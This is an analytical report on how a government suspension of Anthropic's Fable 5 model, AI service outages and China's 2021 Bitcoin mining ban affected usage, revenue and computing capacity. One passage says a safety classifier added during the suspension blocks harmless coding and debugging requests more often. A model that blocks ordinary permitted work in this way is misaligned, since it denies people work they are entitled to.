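Ramp revises its data as late transactions come in, so the apparent dip in September is probably not a real decline. Anthropic gained customers in the month of the suspension and in most months afterwards, which is decent evidence that American businesses did not leave in large numbers. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, because the index would hardly register the loss of one model. A business that paid for Fable 5 on 10 June and for Opus 4.8 on 20 June counts once, as it would have without the order.

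Using data from customers who manage their token spending through its platform, Ramp estimated that Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return, and 11.4% of the money they spent on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of the spending. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes Fable's weak uptake to its price, which is roughly twice Sol's per token. The shares imply that a Fable token cost businesses about twice the average for Anthropic's other models.

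Could the suspension have caused some of that weak uptake? The other candidates differ in how they relate to it.

The price and the 30-day data rule were in place from launch and would have held Fable 5 back even without an interruption, so they can't explain a change between early June and July. But they weaken the comparison with Sol, which may have outsold Fable 5 simply because it was cheaper.

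During the suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique, and it admits that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Many customers bought Fable 5 for coding, so some of them probably found it less useful than before. The change was part of what Anthropic did to get the order lifted, so it belongs in an estimate of how much this episode hurt the company, but not in an estimate of what an 18-day gap does by itself. A model that goes offline because of a technical fault would normally come back unchanged.

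Rival releases are the hardest confound to remove, because their timing interacts with the pause. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 26 June it was withholding the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Businesses were using GPT-5.6 Sol heavily in July, and Anthropic released another model, Opus 5, within weeks. Without the order, Fable 5 would have been the strongest model on sale for most of June. Instead it was on sale for three days, and after its return it had to compete with GLM-5.2 and then Sol. Fable 5 may therefore have lost its head start because of the suspension. That is a lasting loss of a kind, but it happens only when competitors are about to release something. OpenAI is also a poor comparison group, because the same government was holding back its release at the same time.

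Even a severe drop in Fable 5's use would have had a modest effect on Anthropic as a whole. If the suspension had permanently halved the model's use, and none of the lost work had moved to another Claude model, the lost tokens would equal the 6% share Fable still had. Anthropic would then have sold about 6% fewer tokens and earned about 10% less from them than it otherwise would. In practice, much of the lost work would go to Opus or Sonnet, Anthropic's cheaper models, so the loss would be smaller.

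Fable 5 was not on the market long enough for a clean study of lasting effects. On 1 September Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.1 and at the same time cut costs for some users, adjusted the safeguards and added privacy protections for business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 had been the current version for 84 days and was unavailable for 18 of them. That leaves about two months to look for lasting effects on the original model, including August, when many engineers are on holiday.

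### What people expected in June

Some commentators thought the order would help Anthropic, and treating a model as too powerful to export does, in a sense, advertise it. A week after the shutdown, the newsletter The Generalist described the argument that another clash with President Trump might again be "good for business", because Claude's revenue had risen after he declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

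The payments data partly fit this prediction. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in Ramp's index widened from 1.4 points in May to 2.9 in June and 4.2 in October. But Anthropic's monthly gains shrank between June and August, and the launch was also in June and would have drawn customers anyway. The most direct test of the prediction is demand for Fable 5 itself, and businesses bought little of it when it returned. The publicity may have brought customers to Anthropic's cheaper models, but Ramp's figures can't separate that from the growth Anthropic would have had without the clash. It is safer to conclude that the order did no visible harm to Anthropic's standing with American businesses.

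Others expected the main winners to be models that no American agency could switch off. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) called the order "a massive boost to open source models" two days after it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. Ramp tracks a rough proxy for the use of such models, the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms serving many models, including open ones. That share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, about 0.26 points a month, and continued at almost the same pace to 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. In June, 93.2% of the businesses on these platforms were also paying Anthropic, so most were adding suppliers rather than replacing Anthropic.

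These figures don't settle the matter because the businesses in Ramp's data are American. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, and foreign companies and governments have the most reason to worry about a repeat. A foreign bank that decided in June to keep a Chinese model as a backup would not appear in Ramp's data, and it might not show up in traffic figures until the next time an American model went offline.

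Forecasts of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing suggest that the ban had a small lasting effect on investors' expectations. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how the ban would change the listing's date and price on 18 June, and again after the government lifted the order. Its median valuation stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its pessimistic valuation recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, and FutureSearch judged that half to three-quarters of the loss at the pessimistic end had been undone. The remainder reflects the precedent, since a government that has used this power once might use it again. That change can last even if every customer comes back, but it concerns the risk of future suspensions more than the effect of this one.

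### The slowdown in Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. The suspension came just before the slowdown, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

The timing makes it unlikely that the withdrawal slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. All 18 days fell in the second quarter, which had the fastest growth of the three, and Fable 5 was on sale throughout the third. Sales lost in June can't have reduced third-quarter revenue, so only a lasting effect could have done so, and it would have had to be very large. Revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If revenue had grown by 144% again, it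 would have reached about $28.2 billion, or $11.2 billion more than it did. If Fable's share of third-quarter spending was the 11.4% that Ramp measured in its first month back, the model earned Anthropic around $1.9 billion. To close the gap, it would have had to earn about $13 billion, nearly half of the $28.2 billion. A rival model at half the price made up less than a quarter of OpenAI's revenue.

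It is generous to assume that Anthropic's sales would have kept growing 144% a quarter without the order. Few companies sustain that rate for long, and several other things were slowing Anthropic's growth. According to Ramp, businesses paid $0.68 per million tokens in early September, 41% less than at the March peak of $1.15. At that price a seller has to deliver 69% more tokens to earn the same amount. Some large customers had also started to ration AI before the order. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), from 6 June, reported that Uber had capped its employees' use after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months.

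In August, spending per employee fell 9.7% among the top 1% of Ramp's businesses, which provide most of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies. Kharazian suggests that summer holidays may explain the fall, along with falling prices and company rules that make cheaper models the default. By October this group was spending $10,200 per employee a month, up from $7,976 in July, so the August fall did not last. Anthropic was also trying to stop other developers from using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice that brings in revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. A shortage of chips can also limit how many tokens a company sells, whatever the demand.

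Because these figures are quarterly, they could conceal a smaller effect, such as a dip in June and a recovery in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, or about $3.9 billion a month. If April's revenue was $2.9 billion, June's must have been about $4.7 billion to reach the quarter's total, 21% more than May's. If April's was $3.3 billion, June's was $4.3 billion, 11% more than May's. Raising the guess for April by $0.4 billion therefore nearly halves the estimate of June's growth, and annualised revenue only approximates a month's sales. The accounts are consistent with a slow June but are not good evidence of one.

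Demand across all companies kept growing through the autumn. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay for any AI rose one point to 56.8% in October, and their total spending on AI reached a new peak. Token spending that month rose only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, but the average price per token fell 21%, so businesses bought over a quarter more tokens than in September. A permanent loss of 6% of one company's tokens, the severe case for Fable 5, is less than that month's growth in tokens. If rivals picked up the work, the loss would not appear in the total.

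## Service outages and people who lose access to AI

The order against Fable 5 was a single event, but ordinary outages happen so often that researchers can average over dozens of them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 709 disruptions to developers' services at 17 AI companies between January 2025 and October 2026. Each lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average of 3.6 hours. At a randomly chosen moment in that period, there was about a one-in-seven chance that at least one of the 17 companies was having such a disruption.

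An outage this short can show how much people depend on a service at that moment, and sometimes whether they switch to another one, but it can seldom show a lasting change. Even if use triples every year, an eight-hour delay in that growth would leave use only 0.1% below its old path, far less than it varies from day to day. A month-long study looking for a larger effect would also include the next few outages.

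### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock markets record activity minute by minute, so their data can be used to study events that last only an hour or two. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied US trading during ChatGPT outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* Across eight major outages between February and August 2023, volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell roughly 6% below its average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin teach. The drop was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Share prices also varied less, which is consistent with a decline in trading based on information.

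Eight outages make a small sample, but a later study found a similar drop. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, divided trading days into five-minute intervals and looked only at retail investors, meaning individuals who trade for themselves. During outages, their trading volume fell 5.6% and their number of trades fell 6.3%, with 95% confidence intervals for both running from about 1% to 10% or slightly more. The result held when He left out days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a separate study, which found that retail trades began to line up with "AI sentiment" soon after ChatGPT's release and that this alignment faded during outages.

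Figures like these don't show whether investors abandoned trades or made them an hour later. A rebound would also be hard to see. If volume falls 6% during a one-hour outage and investors make up every missing trade over the remaining five and a half hours of the trading day, volume in those hours rises by only about 1%.

### New trading software on Ethereum

Wu's own study uses a timescale of days instead of minutes. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions that anyone can read. Some users run automated trading programs, or bots, and the ledger records each new bot's release and later trades, so Wu could follow the same traders' programming and trading through AI outages. Wu estimated how an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI changes how many of 8,997 accounts release a new bot.

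| Day | Accounts releasing a new bot (usual number = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

The shortfalls on the first three days add up to 85% of a normal day's releases. The rebound on the last day recovered 23% of a normal day's releases, a little over a quarter of the loss. If the traders kept up that pace, they would make up the rest within three more days, but Wu's model ends there, so it can't show whether the remaining releases were delayed longer or permanently lost. Wu estimates a net loss of 15% over the four days, with an interval from almost nothing to 31%.

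Bots that were already running kept trading at 99% of their usual rate during outages, so these traders needed AI to write software but not to run it. The number of accounts releasing programs of any kind, most of which have nothing to do with trading, fell by a statistically insignificant 6%, so a general lull is an unlikely explanation.

The evidence is weaker on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Releases of new bots on Base did not change during outage hours when Wu pooled the data for all the AI companies. The drops Wu highlights came during OpenAI's outages or two days after a disruption, but Wu tested so many outcomes and delays that a few would look significant by chance. The ledger doesn't record which traders use AI or whether they switched to another model, so the one-third drop, like the Italian estimates, is an average over users and non-users.

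### When demand causes the outage

On Monday 2 March 2026, Claude failed for many users. TRT World reported that Anthropic's engineers blamed an unprecedented surge in demand. Daily sign-ups had reached record levels during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over military uses of AI. On Saturday 28 February, Claude had climbed to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. That day, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% from the day before, according to Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads*.

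Because high demand caused the outage, high use afterwards doesn't show how the outage affected use. For example, suppose a service normally handles 100 units of use a day. Publicity raises demand to 130, the servers fail, and use then settles at 125. The outage seems to have raised use by 25% from the normal level, but it lowered use by about 4% from the 130 that the publicity would have sustained.

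Business customers are a flawed comparison group for consumers who lost access, even though their connections mostly kept working, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. The surge came largely through the consumer apps, so the two groups' usage was already following different trends before the failure.

If the fastest-growing services fail most often, a chart will show outages followed by growth, whatever the outages do to users. This bias could affect much of the outage record. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reported that days of major disruption across four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. The figures come from an analysis by Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, of complaints on Downdetector, a site where people report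 faults. Overload accounts for 19% of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry, but companies leave the cause out of 95% of their status reports, so a researcher usually can't tell which outages to exclude.

Outages make better experiments when their cause has nothing to do with demand. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of an AI tool that suggests replies to customer-support agents, describes one such outage on 10 September 2020, when an engineer's load test crashed the system.

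### Three services down at once

A failure of every AI service at once would show how much people lose when they cannot switch to another. Something close to this happened on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok were down together for 93 minutes, according to Ticong (2026) in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that single outages are common but this combination is unusual.

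Accounts of the day give recovery times and complaints but no usage figures. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Complaint counts don't measure how many people waited, gave up or found another tool. Users still had some alternatives, because the fault at Anthropic affected only particular Claude models and Google never confirmed a full outage of Gemini, although some of its users reported errors.

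Claude and Grok began to fail shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI reported problems at 10:43. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Mathrubhumi (2026) found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT, though the timing makes it possible that displaced users contributed. If users leaving one service did overload another, the second service would be useless as a comparison group, because the first outage would have affected it too.

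Ticong also points out that software tied to one company's interface can't switch to a rival automatically unless someone has set that up beforehand. For a business without that setup, the failure of its supplier may be as bad as the failure of all suppliers.

### Going without AI on purpose

Because most outages end within hours, some researchers have asked people to give up AI for longer. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten heavy users in South Korea avoid AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary of the moments when they wanted one. One graduate student put off tasks, planning to start them after the study, and stopped polishing English emails to a professor. The postponed tasks could produce a snapback in AI use, but the AI use for emails was lost, because people rarely go back to correct an email after sending it.

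The study had ten participants, chosen because they relied heavily on AI, so it can't show how common each response is. It ended with interviews, which don't measure how much of the postponed work the participants later did with AI.

Such studies may also miss the most dependent people. One participant said they would not have joined if they had a coding assignment that week. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had the same problem in a trial that let software developers use AI only on a random selection of their tasks. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that developers were unwilling to work without AI and that METR judged the data too unreliable to use. METR (2026) suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly paying participants more. In 2025, METR found that experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed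 it sped them up. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is therefore better evidence that they want it than that it helps them.

### Performance without AI

Loss of skill could lengthen or shorten a suspension's effects. People who can no longer do a task unaided would go back to AI as soon as it returned, while people who relearned the task during a long suspension might need AI less afterwards. Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results.

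In a field experiment, Bastani and co-authors found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later performed worse without it, and that a tutor designed to guide them through the work reduced the harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) summarises that result and reports three further randomised trials with 1,222 adults. In the first two, one group could use GPT-5 while working through 11 or 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

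The best-known medical study, by Budzyń and co-authors, covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the study's figures. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of similar software, over 5,013 examinations.

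| Study | People | Measure, without AI | After using AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first trial | 305 adults | Fraction problems solved | 57% | 74% (never had AI) |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | 585 adults | Fraction problems solved | 71% | 77% (never had AI) |
| Budzyń and co-authors | 19 experienced doctors | Examinations that found an adenoma, a precancerous growth | 22.4% | 28.4% (before AI) |
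| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced doctors | Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | 27.2% | 28.3% (before AI) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced doctors | Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | 36.3% | 31.9% (before AI) |

The first fraction trial exaggerates the damage. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. The researchers therefore kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the control group, so more weak performers remained in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened everyone with a short test before giving anyone AI. The gap between the groups fell from 17 percentage points to 6 and was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer significant.

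Even the smaller gap may not reflect lost skill, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect instant answers and so to give up sooner. The control group had also just practised on problems that many of the others had handed to GPT-5. Participants earned the same pay whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had less reason to keep trying than they would at work. In the second trial, people who said they mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who asked for hints. This difference may not show that copying does the harm, because people chose how to use the tool. Those who chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the control group, so the groups probably differed from the start.

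Other studies found that some of the gain from AI lasts. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, participants who lost AI did no worse than people who had never had it, and the less educated did slightly better. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), customer-support agents who had used an AI tool for about three months and followed its suggestions closely handled chats faster during outages than they had before getting the tool. The researchers take this as a sign of learning. But the estimated time saving was larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the tool worked (10% to 15%). Losing the tool should not make agents faster, so the chats during outages were probably different, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

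One objection to the Polish result is that something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network, though the analysis adjusted for age and sex. Budzyń and a co-author, Marcin Romańczyk, replied in The Hospitalist that detection fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A few careless doctors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a seasonal change could affect several centres at once.

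The Norwegian trial found no significant change after the software's removal among either experienced or less experienced doctors. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but the two intervals overlap (the Polish one runs from 0.53 to 0.89), and the studies counted different growths. The software had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors did find more polyps with it, and their rate after its removal was no lower than at the start. However, they had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could hide a small loss of skill.

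None of these studies measured what happens after people regain access to AI. The fraction trials and the Norwegian trial ended with people working unaided, and the Polish centres were still using the software during the "after" months. The Italian programmers remain the main group that researchers followed after access returned, and only the novices among them showed a possible lasting loss. Researchers could get a first answer by extending the fraction trials slightly, giving participants GPT-5 back for a few more problems and counting how often they use it. Each session took about 15 minutes and cost less than $4 a person.

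## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

In the spring of 2021, China closed its Bitcoin mines within about six weeks, and nearly half of the world's mining capacity stopped. These mines are halls of specialised machines that earn digital currency by computing around the clock. Outages and the order against Fable 5 left the computers behind the service able to do other work, but China's ban shut down the computers themselves. It is the clearest case of a large, power-hungry computing load going offline in one country at short notice. China intended the ban to be permanent, but it worked like a suspension for the worldwide network because the lost capacity came back, mostly in other countries.

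### Why the remaining miners earned more

Bitcoin, like Ethereum, records its transactions on a blockchain. Mining machines compete to add each new block of transactions by guessing numbers until one fits a rule, and the winner earns new bitcoins plus fees. The hash rate is the number of guesses all the machines make per second, usually given in exahashes (quintillions of guesses) per second, or EH/s. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimated that in May 2021 about 2.9 million machines were producing 160 EH/s and drawing about 13 gigawatts (GW) of electricity.

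Bitcoin's software is designed to produce one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the difficulty adjustment makes the guessing harder if blocks have come too quickly and easier if they have come too slowly. The reward for a block doesn't depend on how many machines are running, so miners compete for shares of a fixed income.

Suppose 100 identical machines find 144 blocks a day, or 1.44 each, and 45 of them shut down. At first the remaining machines still find 1.44 blocks each, so the network produces only 79 a day. Once the software has made the guessing easier, the network returns to 144 blocks a day, and each remaining machine finds 2.62, or 82% more than before. The owners of the idle machines can earn that higher income too if they can plug them in somewhere else. On this reasoning, *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez,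 Ladda and colleagues, 2024) predicts that the hash rate will return to its old level after a national ban, provided the ban does not permanently lower Bitcoin's price.

Under the same rule, a machine that sits idle in June can't make up the work in July, because other miners have already collected June's coins.

### Seven months to recover

In March 2021 Inner Mongolia became the first Chinese province to ban mining for environmental reasons. On 21 May a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a national crackdown to prevent financial risks, according to Reuters' *China vows to crack down on bitcoin mining, trading activities* (2021). Sichuan, Xinjiang and other provinces issued bans over the following weeks. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that in September the national planning agency prohibited new mining projects to save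 energy and cut carbon emissions.

Estimates of the fall in hash rate depend on the dates they compare. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, put it at 38% in June. De Vries and colleagues found a fall of 45% between May and the start of July. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, measured 51% from the mid-May peak to the low point in early July. The lowest single day was 27 June, at 57.47 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That is 64% below the May figure, but one day's figure is unreliable because analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly blocks appear, and luck alone can easily move a day's count of blocks by 10%.

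By 21 December the hash rate had reached 193.64 EH/s, almost its old peak, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s. The recovery took about seven months. Because the network had been growing before the ban, it is better to compare the hash rate with its likely level without the ban than with the old peak. Cambridge's country figures imply a worldwide average of about 149 EH/s in January 2021 and 188 EH/s in January 2022. If the growth between January and May 2021 (from 149 to 160) had continued, the network would have reached about 184 EH/s by January 2022. It was therefore roughly back on its old path, although four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

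Bitcoin's price is the main confound. It fell by over 10% after the May announcement, according to Forkast's *China announces plan to crack down on Bitcoin mining*, and roughly halved between April and July. A lower price makes some miners outside China switch off too. The remaining machines eventually earned more bitcoin to make up for it, but only after the software had made the guessing easier, which lags behind the loss of machines. Some miners elsewhere may therefore have stopped in June because of the price. In the 2025–26 slump, Bitcoin's price fell by about half from its October 2025 high, and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that the hash rate had dropped about 12% from its December peak by mid-2026. Price alone could hardly have removed 45% of the network in six weeks in 2021.

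Bitcoin's price matters more for the recovery. It set a record in November 2021, which gave miners everywhere a reason to add machines. Some of the capacity added that autumn would have come online without the ban, and some might not have if the price had stayed low. Mining capacity's return to its old peak therefore doesn't show that the Chinese machines were running again.

### Where the capacity went

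The Cambridge researchers map mining using data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards. The pools record their members' internet addresses, and the researchers extrapolate from pools that cover between 32% and 38% of the hash rate. Their map stops in January 2022. Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners, has published a separate series since then, but it mixes Luxor's own data with estimates, so the two are not strictly comparable.

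| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 (Cambridge) | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% | – |
| April 2021 (Cambridge) | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| August 2021 (Cambridge) | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| January 2022 (Cambridge) | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| June 2026 (Luxor) | 12.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining was already shrinking before the ban, as Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. It fell by about 1.6 percentage points a month between September 2019 and April 2021. At that pace it would have reached about 32% by January 2022, so the ban explains perhaps 11 of the 25 points that China lost after April. American mining had also been growing fast, by about 2 EH/s a month in the first half of 2021, but after June it grew by about 6 EH/s a month. That acceleration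 is better evidence of displacement than the rise in America's share, because the share would have risen automatically when Chinese machines shut down.

Trucks carried some of the machines from China into Kazakhstan, where mining firms received many calls from owners looking for space, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to stop, and the government raised taxes and pursued unregistered operators. The industry did not settle in Kazakhstan, which had about 15 EH/s by June 2026, although the global network had grown several times larger.

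China's recorded hash rate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could build so many hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that some miners never stopped and used foreign servers to disguise their location. The worldwide total supports this, because it rose by only about 16 EH/s between August and September. Even if all of that increase came from China, about 14.5 EH/s of China's September total, equal to 12% of the August network, must already have been running in August but attributed to other countries, unless miners elsewhere shut down at the same time. Ireland and Germany, where the researchers know of no significant mining, accounted for 9.2% of the hash rate in the August map. The worldwide total fell by about as much as China's share after the ban, so most Chinese capacity did stop, but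 the shutdown was not complete even in August.

### Electricity and carbon

The network's electricity use is harder to determine than its hash rate because nobody meters it. Researchers estimate it from assumptions about which machines are running, and newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. If miners had replaced half of the lost capacity with machines twice as efficient as the old ones and restarted the other half on the old machines, the hash rate would have recovered fully while electricity use stayed 11% below its old level.

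De Vries and colleagues estimate the network's demand at about 13 GW in May 2021 and 13.39 GW in August. These estimates would mean that electricity use recovered before the hash rate did, since the August hash rate was only about 121 EH/s, a quarter below May's. They also imply that each guess took 37% more electricity than in May. Higher earnings could explain part of that increase, because they make old, inefficient machines worth running again, but 37% in three months seems too large for that explanation alone. If electricity per guess had stayed at its May level, the network would have used about 7 GW in early July and 10 GW in August.

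The same commentary gives the best-known estimate of how the ban changed the mix of electricity used for mining. De Vries and colleagues matched Cambridge's map to each country's electricity mix. The share from renewables fell from an average of 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, the share from natural gas doubled to 30.8%, and the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour rose 17%, from 478 to 558 grams. They suggest that miners lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and that many moved to Kazakhstan, whose coal plants emit more than China's for the same output.

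This estimate could be too high or too low. The August map assigns no mining to China, though at least some continued there, and if the hidden machines ran on hydropower, the true mix was cleaner. Leaving out Ireland and Germany raises the figure by 3%, to 574 grams. Comparing August with a yearly average is also misleading, because Chinese miners used to move to Sichuan for the rainy season, which raised that province's share of Chinese mining from 14.9% to 61.1% in 2020. Without the ban, August 2021 would probably have been cleaner than the average month, so the ban's effect that month was probably larger than 17%. The emission factors date from 2019. Estimates of the renewable share at the time ranged from 39% in Cambridge's survey to 73% from the crypto firm CoinShares, a wider gap than the change de Vries and colleagues found.

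Their estimate of total emissions, 65.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, also depends on the 13.39 GW. At 10 GW, August's emissions would have been about 48 million tonnes a year, less than the 54 million that May's electricity use would have caused with the 2020 mix. The evidence that each unit of electricity became dirtier is therefore stronger than the evidence that emissions rose immediately. If the mix stayed as dirty as in August, emissions would have passed their old level once the hash rate recovered. Forecasts made before the ban did not predict the size of the change in the mix. Ibañez and colleagues report that Sang and co-authors expected a Chinese ban to lower emissions by 0.2% if mining spread in proportion to its existing locations, or to raise them by 4.4% if miners moved to the most profitable places.

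### The map in 2026

Worldwide Bitcoin mining recovered within seven months, but the change in its location has lasted for more than five years. China's share is 12.2%, about a quarter of what it was just before the ban. China still mines more than it did then, at about 115 EH/s compared with roughly 74 EH/s in the spring of 2021. It probably uses less electricity to do so, since modern machines would only need to use less than about 64% as much electricity per guess as 2021 machines did.

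Enforcement still seems to matter. Chinese mining fell 21%, from about 145 EH/s in late 2025 (Hashrate Index, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025) to 115 EH/s in June 2026, while mining in the rest of the world fell about 7%. Analysts quoted by the news site ForkLog linked an earlier part of the decline to police raids in Xinjiang in December. The estimates are too rough to prove the link. Luxor's figure for mid-2025 was 125 EH/s, so part of the swing may be estimation error.

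It is much less clear how long the dirtier power mix lasted, since Cambridge's map ends seven months after the crackdown. The mix has probably changed more than once, because mining has since grown on cheap hydropower in Paraguay and Ethiopia, and also in Russia, where the hash rate had fallen by more than a third between August 2021 and January 2022.

Demand for AI computing is now also moving mining capacity. Companies that own mines have signed more than $70 billion of contracts to supply AI and other high-performance computing, and some are converting their sites. The hash rate of publicly listed miners fell 23%, but the worldwide total rose back above 1,000 EH/s in October, its highest since March, according to Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026). Smaller miners appear to be buying the displaced machines and running them elsewhere, as they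 did in 2021, though nobody knows how many are back on the network.

### How far AI computing resembles mining

Bitcoin mining and AI both fill buildings with chips that draw power almost continuously and can be moved by truck. AI chips may be easier to reuse. Bitcoin machines can only mine, whereas miners of Ethereum used graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that also runs most AI models. Ju and colleagues used this difference to test whether flexible hardware helps a network survive a shock. Ethereum's hash rate fell 26% after the ban, half as much as Bitcoin's. Bitcoin's block production also became more concentrated relative to Ethereum's, going from the equivalent of about 13 equally large producers to about 11, and the effect lasted over 180 days.

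That comparison is weaker evidence about the chips than it seems. Only about a quarter of Ethereum mining was in China, so Ethereum was less exposed to the ban than Bitcoin. Ju and colleagues adjust for this, but with only two networks, each with a single exposure figure, no adjustment can separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the chips.

Their other case is closer to how an AI company would respond. In November 2022 the German hosting company Hetzner shut down servers that supported about 20% of the stake on Solana, a blockchain whose operators pledge coins (the stake) to validate transactions instead of running mining machines. The operators moved their software to other hosts, and within about 49 days the network was as decentralised as before. An AI service can likewise move its work to another country without moving chips, if it can find spare ones there. But it also has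 to move its models and its customers' data, which some laws restrict, whereas a mining machine needs little more than electricity and an internet connection.

Housing AI chips costs far more than housing mining machines. CoinShares puts the cost per megawatt at $0.7–1 million for a mining site and $8–15 million for an AI site, according to Frances in *Bitcoin News Today*. The machines that stopped in 2021 had been drawing about 5.9 GW. At these prices, new sites for that load would cost $4–6 billion for mining and $47–88 billion for AI. An AI load of that size would be unlikely to reappear abroad within seven months unless suitable buildings were already standing. Miners also tolerate interruptions that AI customers will not. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that mines can power down at once when electricity is scarce, which AI sites cannot yet do.

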